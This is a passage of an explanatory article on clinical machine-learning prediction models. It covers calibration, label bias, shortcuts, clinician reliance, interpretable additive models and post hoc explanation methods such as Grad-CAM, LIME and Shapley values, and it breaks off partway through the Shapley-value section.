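# Understanding and challenging machine learning predictions in medicine

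## What does a clinical prediction model do, and how can it mislead a clinician?

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into a diagnosis, a risk or a treatment suggestion. Some models are short formulas a doctor could work out on paper, such as scores that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a complicated function to the records of many past patients. Hospitals use these models to flag patients who may be getting worse, to help read scans and to decide who receives extra care.

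Every clinical prediction model is sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is the clinician who reads its output. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and step in, as Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies. This oversight only helps if the clinician can tell a wrong output from a right one. Following a single prediction from the patient's record to the screen helps show why that is hard.

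### From the record to the screen

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, supplies a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025.

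The model uses information already in the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

Developers train a sepsis model on past patients, each with a training label that says whether the patient had sepsis. No field in the medical record reliably states this, so developers infer it from other entries. They label a patient as having sepsis if staff took a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics, and a standard score of organ function worsened by two points or more around the same time. The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did. If nobody suspected an infection or ordered a culture, the patient counts as free of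 sepsis.

Training then adjusts a function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The Epic model uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. At Mass General Brigham, the hospital group in Massachusetts that Dutta and colleagues studied, the training data came from about 250,000 patient visits. The model outputs a score between 0 and 100, which can be mistaken for a percentage. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

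The hospital also has to set a threshold, the score above which an alert appears. In the Mass General Brigham data, a threshold of 9 flagged 82% of the visits with sepsis and 19% of the visits without it. Because only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, about one flagged visit in nine was a true case. The hospitals ran the model silently during this test, so no clinician saw the scores. Where the alerts are live, a nurse or doctor has to examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert, usually without seeing how sepsis was defined or why the threshold was chosen.

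### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Statisticians judge a model's scores on two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model gives higher scores to patients who go on to have the event than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

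A model can rank patients well but estimate their risks badly, or the reverse. In an invented example, a model sorts 300 patients into three groups of 100 and gives them risks of 5%, 20% and 50%. The event then occurs in 10, 35 and 70 patients, respectively. The groups are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.78, which many hospitals would accept. Yet every predicted risk is too low. A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 30% or more would leave the whole middle group untreated, although 35 of them will have the event. Correcting the predicted risks to 10%, 35% and 70% would fix the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

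A real model can also rank patients well and still overestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110. Researchers nonetheless check calibration far less often than discrimination, and a clinician who knows only a model's AUC can't tell whether a predicted risk of 20% is accurate.

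### A prediction is not advice about treatment

Even an accurate risk prediction describes what happened to similar patients under the care they received. A clinician choosing a treatment wants to know what would happen to this patient with the treatment and without it. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) calls these causal "what if?" questions and says they cannot be answered by ordinary machine learning, which has no model of what an intervention does.

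The confusion can kill patients even while the model's performance figures improve. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours because they are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients more likely to benefit.

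In an invented example, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive six months when everyone receives radiotherapy. The centre then follows the model and stops treating patients with fast tumours, whose six-month survival drops to 20%. If the two groups are equal in size, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Anyone monitoring discrimination would conclude that the model is working better, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours now die within six months.

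*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, for whom a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The unit does not offer ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies without it, and the death becomes part of the data used to retrain the model, which makes the model more likely to predict death for similar patients.

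Good calibration does not protect against this either. For a simplified setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no patient feature, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is useless for the treatment decision if it is well calibrated both before its introduction and after doctors start acting on it. If outcomes still match the old predictions after doctors have changed their treatment, the change made no difference to outcomes. Doctors can still use risk to guide treatment. They sensibly give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, but they know from trials, not from the risk score, that the drugs work.

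### Four sources of error

Some miscalibration has an ordinary cause, such as fitting too flexible a model to too few patients. The errors below are harder to detect because a model can have any of them and still do well on its developers' tests.

The label a model is trained to predict can be a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The developers had trained the model to predict next year's medical costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. Race was not an input. The model was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and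 White patients $34,059.

At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions because they received less care, so a model that predicted cost accurately necessarily understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have passed cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The original study covered only one algorithm at one academic hospital, but the algorithm's manufacturer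 then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the result.

Other models rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no valid clinical link to the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites models that used chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Because doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, a model that relies on drains will do well on patients who have already been diagnosed but may miss untreated patients who still need the diagnosis. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, chest X-ray models during the COVID-19 pandemic used the fonts of hospitals' text annotations and whether staff had taken the image with a portable machine, which they tend to do for very ill patients. Audits were needed to find these shortcuts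 because the models' accuracy figures looked excellent.

A model can also mislead when its training data don't represent the patients it is used on. Doctors commonly measure troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, only when they already think a heart attack is likely, so only a minority of patients have a result on record. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a model that treats the other results as missing by chance would probably predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that tests more routinely. Some groups of patients can also be underrepresented or poorly recorded in the data. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models of intensive-care death, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks all performed worse in poorer populations. Plausible explanations include sparse data and differences in access to care.

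Finally, the hospital using a model may differ from the one where it was trained, or may change over time. Researchers call this dataset shift. A model from a university hospital that sees many severe cases can overstate risk in a regional hospital that sees few. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 in outside validations. The second version does better, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. All four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues had done so, and the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Even then, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of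 its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown the problem.

### Random error and systematic bias

Unlike ordinary noise, these four problems cause errors that don't average out. If a blood-pressure cuff reads a few points high on one occasion and a few points low on the next, averaging five readings removes most of the error. But if a cuff always reads ten points too high on people with large arms, five readings from such a patient will all be wrong by the same amount, and their close agreement will make the wrong answer more convincing.

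A systematically biased model errs consistently for an identifiable kind of patient or input. More data, repeated measurement and an honest display of the remaining uncertainty help against random error but mostly fail against systematic bias. A model trained on more records with the same faulty label learns the same error, and several models trained on those records will tend to agree because they share it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that less biased data can help with shortcuts in medical images, but additional data do not necessarily help.

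It does help to find the affected group and remove the cause of the bias. In the cost case, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace the label, future cost, with an index that combined cost and health. They kept the same kind of inputs and the same training process. In the national data, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Systematic bias, unlike noise, also has a pattern that a clinician can learn and watch for.

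### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

The harm a model causes depends on both its errors and how the clinician responds to its output. Overreliance, also called automation bias, means accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance requires accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, and researchers need to measure these two abilities separately.

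An invented example shows why. A model gives yes-or-no answers on 100 patients and gets 80 right. One doctor accepts every answer, so 80 of her decisions are correct. Another overrules 15 of the 20 wrong answers but also 15 of the 80 right ones, and also makes 80 correct decisions. Their overall accuracy is identical, but the first doctor catches none of the model's errors, while the second catches most of them and introduces just as many new ones. Training that made both doctors more sceptical would help the first and might well harm the second.

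A clinician can report moderate trust in a model and still follow its every suggestion, so asking clinicians how much they trust a model is not enough to show how much they rely on it. Yet of the 57 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues that measured trust, 41 used mainly self-report. Researchers can get more direct evidence of reliance by planting wrong predictions and counting how many people accept them.

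The setting affects how readily clinicians trust or dismiss a model's predictions. In Wong and colleagues' Michigan study, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the alert threshold. At the 13% threshold, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 87% of the time but would miss every flagged patient who had sepsis. It would be a little unfair to call that carelessness, because frequent false alarms give people good reason to discount the next one.

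### Critiquing a model and challenging a prediction

"Checking the AI" can refer to two different activities for clinicians, though people often speak of them as one. Model critique means testing a model against data and clinical knowledge to find where and why it fails. It requires time, data from many patients with known outcomes, and someone able to analyse that data. Challenging a prediction means deciding whether to act on one output for one patient, typically within minutes and before anyone knows the outcome.

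Doubting a single prediction and doubting the model require different evidence. A single outcome can hardly refute a risk estimate, because if the estimate is right, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event. But the clinician may know a fact that the model lacks. Suppose a sepsis alert rests largely on a fast heart rate, and the patient mentions that she ran out of her beta-blocker two days ago, which nobody has entered in the record. The doctor then has grounds to doubt this alert but has learned almost nothing about the model's general quality. Conversely, a model with a poor record can still be right about a particular patient.

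Case-by-case review is a weak defence against systematic bias, and the cost case offers some evidence of this. Primary care doctors received information about patients above a certain score and considered whom to enrol in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. They conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the doctors' effect, since by the researchers' own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Administrative rules also shaped enrolment, so the figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement.

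A conscientious doctor could miss the problem because each patient arrived with a plausible score, and the bias became visible only when someone compared thousands of Black and White patients with the same score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of undertreatment. A critique of the whole model can supply that knowledge, provided its findings reach the person deciding about the next patient.

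## What makes a clinical model interpretable?

A model is interpretable if a person can read its own structure and follow it from input to output. This definition doesn't specify how much of the structure the person has to understand, and people often mean quite different things when they call a model interpretable. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separated several of these meanings, and later surveys and benchmarks still use its terms.

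### One word, several meanings

The strictest form of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability is a weaker requirement that each input, parameter and calculation make sense by itself, even if nobody could hold the whole model in mind. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether developers can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

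People also call a model interpretable when an individual output comes with a reason, such as "the risk is high because this patient is 84 and breathing fast". In an interpretable model, that reason can come from the model's own parts. For an opaque model, a separate method has to produce a post hoc explanation, which may not match what the model used.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats simulatability as the most demanding level, so a model that a person can work through by hand also has readable parts and understandable training. The reverse doesn't hold, because no doctor could work through a logistic regression with 4,000 inputs at the bedside, even though its training is well understood and every input has a weight.

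Lipton also warns against judging a model's interpretability by its type. A very long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree that applies ten yes-or-no tests to each patient can have 1,024 endpoints, so a doctor could trace one patient's path in a minute without understanding the whole tree. Even a simple linear model's weights mean little to a clinician if its inputs are heavily processed combinations of measurements.

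Developers benefit most from being able to read a model's parts and understand how it was trained, because they have to find faults that affect patients they will never meet. A bedside clinician with a few minutes for one patient mostly needs a reason for the model's output and some knowledge of its limits, such as which patients it was trained on and what information it lacks. If the model is short enough to work through by hand, doing so also helps her spot a wrong or missing input.

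*Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, by Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, suggests that patients may want to know which characteristics led to a prediction and what they could change to alter it. The second question needs a careful answer, because a change that lowers the model's output may not improve the patient's health. For example, if only very ill people receive a certain drug, a model may predict a lower risk for a patient who stops taking it.

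### Scores, rules and curves

Point scores are the interpretable models clinicians know best. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The doctor adds up the points and looks up the risk for that total. Developers often build such scores by fitting a regression and rounding its weights to whole numbers. Anyone can check the sum, but the cut-offs are crude. For example, a patient gains one point for age at 65 and no more for growing older.

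A short rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies gives the prediction. An invented list for pneumonia might read: if the patient is over 80 and breathing fast, the risk of death is 30%; otherwise, if the patient has cancer, 20%; otherwise, 5%. Such a list is quick to use, but a reader can't interpret a rule without the ones above it. The 20% applies only to patients with cancer who aren't both over 80 and breathing fast.

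Generalised additive models replace points with curves. The formula is:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not. The k features, such as age or temperature, are x1 to xk, and E[y], the expected value of y, is the probability of death for patients with those features. Each f is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values, and b is the baseline, or intercept. The function g is called the link. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Contributions add up on this scale, and the total converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

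Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A more flexible curve can stay flat until age 50 and then rise, a shape that a single weight cannot represent. Because the model only adds the contributions together, a reader can look at one curve at a time.

In an invented example, a model's baseline score for pneumonia is -2.2, which by itself corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A patient's age adds 0.8 and her asthma adds -0.5, for a total of -1.9 and a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.9), or 13%. Without the asthma term, the total would be -1.4 and the risk 20%. If the hospital sends home everyone below 15%, it sends her home only because of the asthma term. A doctor would find it odd that asthma lowers her predicted risk, since asthma is a lung disease.

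### Asthma and pneumonia

That oddity comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s that compared machine learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reanalyses one of the datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, with 46 features drawn from their history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. About 11% of the patients (1,542) died.

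Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a method that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule matched the data because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Hospitals that used the models' predictions to decide whom to admit could therefore have sent home patients whose low death rate depended on being admitted.

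The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew of ways to repair this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers instead used readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had made the same error about asthma, but the error was in a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

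Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same patients. A reader can inspect its curve for each of the 46 features and its heat map for each of ten feature pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects nobody had noticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits those terms.

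They propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion is simple because each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the average score. Redrawing requires a value that can't be estimated from the data. In the invented example above, deleting the asthma term gives the patient a 20% risk, while changing it from -0.5 to +0.5 gives 29%. Choosing between the two takes clinical judgement, because it would be unethical to withhold intensive care from people with asthma to measure their risk without it. The study shows how to repair the model but does not test an edited model on patients.

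Caruana advises keeping a suspect feature such as asthma in the model rather than removing it from the data before training. If developers drop it, related features such as wheezing can absorb part of the same effect, where developers are unlikely to look for it. He also notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer that wants to forecast what will happen under usual care, although the same curve would be dangerous if used to guide treatment.

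The pneumonia model is small enough for an expert to read in full. A second model in the 2015 study, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms, too many curves for anyone to read. But each term contributes a single number for a given patient, so software can sort the numbers and show the largest. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from frequent hospital stays, including 19 in the past 12 months. For another with nearly the same risk, they came from six drugs that indicated aggressive chemotherapy. These reasons are exact because the model adds up these same numbers to make its prediction, although six of them can't account for the whole prediction.

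### Naming the findings first

Additive models are interpretable only if each input is meaningful on its own. A single pixel in an X-ray isn't, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless in practice, even if it were easy to read. One option is to have the model output its findings before it gives a diagnosis. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes concept-based methods that relate a prediction to clinical terms or to standard scores such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to report breast images.

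A concept bottleneck model is designed to be interpretable. A neural network first estimates a fixed list of named findings from the image, and a second, usually simpler, stage predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. For example, suppose the first stage gives a chest X-ray 0.9 for a cloudy area in the lung, 0.2 for fluid around the lung and 0.1 for an enlarged heart, and the second stage turns these into an 80% probability of pneumonia. A radiologist who sees no cloudy area can change the 0.9 to 0 and see how the prediction changes. The training data takes more work to prepare, because someone has to label the findings as well as the diagnosis.

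The first stage remains opaque, and its scores can carry information unrelated to the findings they are named for. Suppose it gives a cloudy area 0.93 on images from portable machines and 0.88 on equally cloudy images from fixed ones. A radiologist would read both as "present", but the second stage can learn to treat the higher score as a sign of pneumonia. It would then be using the type of machine as a shortcut, as the COVID-19 models did, through a score meant to measure only cloudiness.

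Researchers call this leakage. It is a particular risk when developers train the two stages together, because any extra information that improves the diagnosis then improves the training score. Rounding each finding to yes or no before passing it on reduces leakage but may not eliminate it, since a first stage that wrongly reports fluid on portable images still passes on which machine took them. Leakage also weakens the radiologist's correction. If the 0.9 carried information about the machine as well as the lung, changing it to 0 alters both.

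### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many developers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. On tabular data, meaning rows of patients and columns of measurements, the evidence for this is weak. The 2015 study compared the same methods on both of its tasks:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
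| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that 1990s neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

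Models simple enough for a doctor to calculate by hand do seem to predict somewhat less accurately. When the researchers divided age and other continuous measurements into bands chosen by medical experts, the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, found a larger gap in data on 30,389 patients with heart failure. MAGGIC, a risk score that clinicians use, had an AUC of 0.693 for predicting death within a year, compared with 0.725 for a neural network and 0.731 for a random forest. They did not test an additive model, so this gap may not apply to interpretable models other than MAGGIC.

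*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and much larger benchmark, tested interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from many fields. The best methods for predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines (a current form of the additive model with pairs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most clinical predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best, so a hospital's developers would have to try several. Some methods, particularly those that search for very compact models, also took far longer to train.

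Billa and colleagues included no opaque models in their benchmark, so it can't directly measure any accuracy lost by using a readable model. They cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. Imrie and colleagues, who favour post hoc methods, concede that opaque models are "far from always" better outside fields such as imaging and language. A developer who wants to use an opaque model for tabular data should therefore have to show that it beats a well-built additive model on that data.

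Even then, a small advantage in AUC may not be worthwhile. The asthma pattern held in both the training and test patients because both groups had received the same care. Correcting the model for it would probably lower the measured AUC but make the model safer for admission decisions.

None of the comparisons above includes images, for which neural networks are the standard method. The realistic alternative to an opaque network is another network with a readable stage, such as a concept bottleneck, whose accuracy depends on its list of findings. The bottleneck need not lose accuracy if those findings capture everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis. If they leave something out, a strict bottleneck discards that information, while a leaky one passes it on without naming it. Leakage can make a concept bottleneck look as accurate as an opaque network because the bottleneck is partly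 working like one. A claim that readability does not reduce accuracy on images therefore needs a test for leakage as well as an accuracy figure.

### Readable models that mislead

A person can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, often because its features are correlated. Urea and creatinine, two waste products in the blood, both rise when the kidneys fail. In an invented example, they always rise together, and a one-unit rise in both should add 0.6 to the log-odds of death. A model can give urea 0.6 and creatinine nothing, or 0.3 to each, or 1.0 to urea and -0.4 to creatinine. All three versions make the same predictions for these patients, but a doctor reading the last one might conclude that creatinine is protective. The predictions would differ only for a patient with one raised and the other normal.

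The meaning of a weight also depends on what else is in the model. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups are more vulnerable to flu and more likely to be vaccinated, so a model without those features can link vaccination to higher risk.

Some curves reflect how staff keep records more than how patients fall ill. In the pneumonia data, a missing urea result lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range, which the researchers didn't realize at first. Staff had apparently considered those rates normal, and the dataset coded them as zero.

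In the model's curve for age, the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They say that overfitting or a correlation with something unmeasured could also be responsible, and they warn against interpreting any of the model's curves as causal.

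Reading the model would not reveal a bad label either. If the cost-prediction model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had been additive, its curves would probably have looked sensible, with more illness and more past appointments predicting higher costs.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' requests only partly match the researchers' definitions. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto, and asked them to imagine an unexpected warning of cardiac arrest, or a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The doctors wanted to know which features had driven the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They also asked how certain the model was, what change in the patient had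 set off the alert, and where the model was known to perform poorly. The doctors could accept a less accurate model if they understood why it underperformed.

Few of these requests require a model simple enough for a doctor to calculate by hand. One senior intensive care doctor wanted to see the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help. The doctors liked the idea of being shown similar past patients for difficult diagnoses, but not for urgent decisions. Most of the ten doctors already knew something about machine learning, and all worked in acute care, so family doctors might well answer differently.

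Developers can't safely guess these preferences. In the heart-failure study, Lahav and colleagues showed 14 doctors different combinations of information about the neural network and asked how confident they felt in it. Thirty machine learning experts predicted the doctors' answers. The combination the experts expected to do best came behind four others, and the doctors felt less confident with the longest combination than with some shorter ones. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and a doctor's confidence can rise without her judgement improving.

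The 2026 survey by Ketabi and colleagues put 30 questions to 46 radiologists and trainees. Both senior radiologists and trainees wanted predictions based on relevant image features, and heatmaps that show which parts of the image the model used. Among radiologists with more than ten years' experience, 86% also chose standard scoring systems such as BI-RADS as something that makes a model explainable, but none of the trainees did. The senior group had only about 14 people, but their answer fits the idea behind concept bottlenecks, that a model's output should use terms its users already work with.

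Forty-two of the 46 radiologists said that explainability was necessary for trust, yet most said they could still use an unexplained model if it consistently performed as well as a radiologist. Although 86% of the senior group worried about bias in the data or training, only half thought that an explainable model would reveal it better. The asthma case gives some reason to think it would, but the cost case supports their doubts.

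Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. Each tried a mock-up that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, which means that treatment no longer controls the virus. The participants looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, because they use these to judge risk themselves. They also wanted the model to include housing, insurance and family support. Some of their complaints were about labelling, such as a chart that numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them. One participant also wanted to know when a note about drug use had been recorded.

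One clinician said they would open the explanation only if the prediction clashed with their own impression of the patient. Others had little use for a risk figure unless it came with something they could do about it. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, that would be the first thing to fix. It is natural to read a list of contributions as causes in this way, but the asthma term is a reason not to. Lack of transport may account for half of a predicted risk because it tends to accompany poverty or unstable housing, which a bus pass would not change.

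## How are opaque models explained after the fact, and are the explanations faithful?

Developers explain an opaque model by running a second method on it after training. This method produces a heatmap, a list of how much each input contributed to the prediction, or a similar past case. Each method answers a narrower question than "why did the model predict this?", and clinicians can make mistakes if they treat it as an answer to the broader one. Language models can also write out reasons in sentences, which raises separate problems.

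### Heatmaps and Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a diagnosis would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Maps made pixel by pixel tend to look speckled, so researchers often use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works on a coarser grid deep inside the network.

The last filtering layer of an image network produces many small grids, called channels, that each show where one learned pattern appears. One of the chest X-ray networks in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) has 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to that channel. It then adds the weighted channels cell by cell, sets negative totals to zero and stretches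 the resulting grid over the X-ray.

In an invented example, a pneumonia network has only two channels. One responds to cloudy texture and has a weight of 2, and the other responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of -1. A cell with 0.8 for cloudiness and 0.3 for edges gets 1.3 and lights up. A cell with 0.1 for cloudiness and 0.9 for edges gets -0.7, which is set to zero, so it stays dark.

Grad-CAM therefore shows where in an image the network found evidence for a diagnosis. It doesn't show what the network found there, because the channels in a real network aren't labeled with names like "cloudy texture". It also leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, and its grid is so coarse that a small nodule may fill only part of one cell.

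Saliency maps show where the evidence lies but not what it is, as Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) put it in *DDxBasis*. A map can therefore highlight the same region for a valid or an invalid reason. For example, one model might detect a collapsed lung by the thin edge of the lung, and another by a shortcut, the chest drain used to treat it. Both maps could mark the same part of the chest, and a radiologist might approve of both.

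### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one for cases close to the patient's. For an 80-year-old with low oxygen, the software makes up many patients with slightly different ages, oxygen levels and other values, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, counting a made-up patient more heavily the more they resemble the real one. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.

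The software divides an image into patches and blanks out random combinations of them. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each X-ray.

LIME shows which features matter in a simple model that imitates the original near one patient. It leaves out the original model's behaviour further away, as well as any nearby bend or jump that a straight line can't follow. If the predicted risk jumps at age 80, the weight for age will depend on how wide a range of ages the software tried. Blanking out patches of an X-ray causes another difficulty, because the resulting image resembles nothing in the training data. The model may respond to a black patch differently than it would to healthy lung in the same place.

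### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. When used to explain a prediction, they give each of a patient's features a share of the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death at baseline, 20% when it has only the patient's age, 25% when it has only her low oxygen level, and 45% when it has both. (These risks are invented.) The two features together add 35 points, but the effect of each depends on which comes first:

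| Order | Points added by age | Points added by low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 25 (from 20% to 45%) |
| Oxygen first | 20 (from 25% to 45%) | 15 (from 10% to 25%) |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to the 35-point rise. The two features would add only 10 and 15 points on their own. The other 10 points appear only when the patient is both old and short of oxygen, and the method splits them equally between the two features.

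With k features, the value for feature i is:

value of i = sum over all S of [s! (k - s - 1)! / k!] × [v(S and i) - v(S)]

S is any set of features other than i, s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only those features. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. When the model has two features, this share is always one half.

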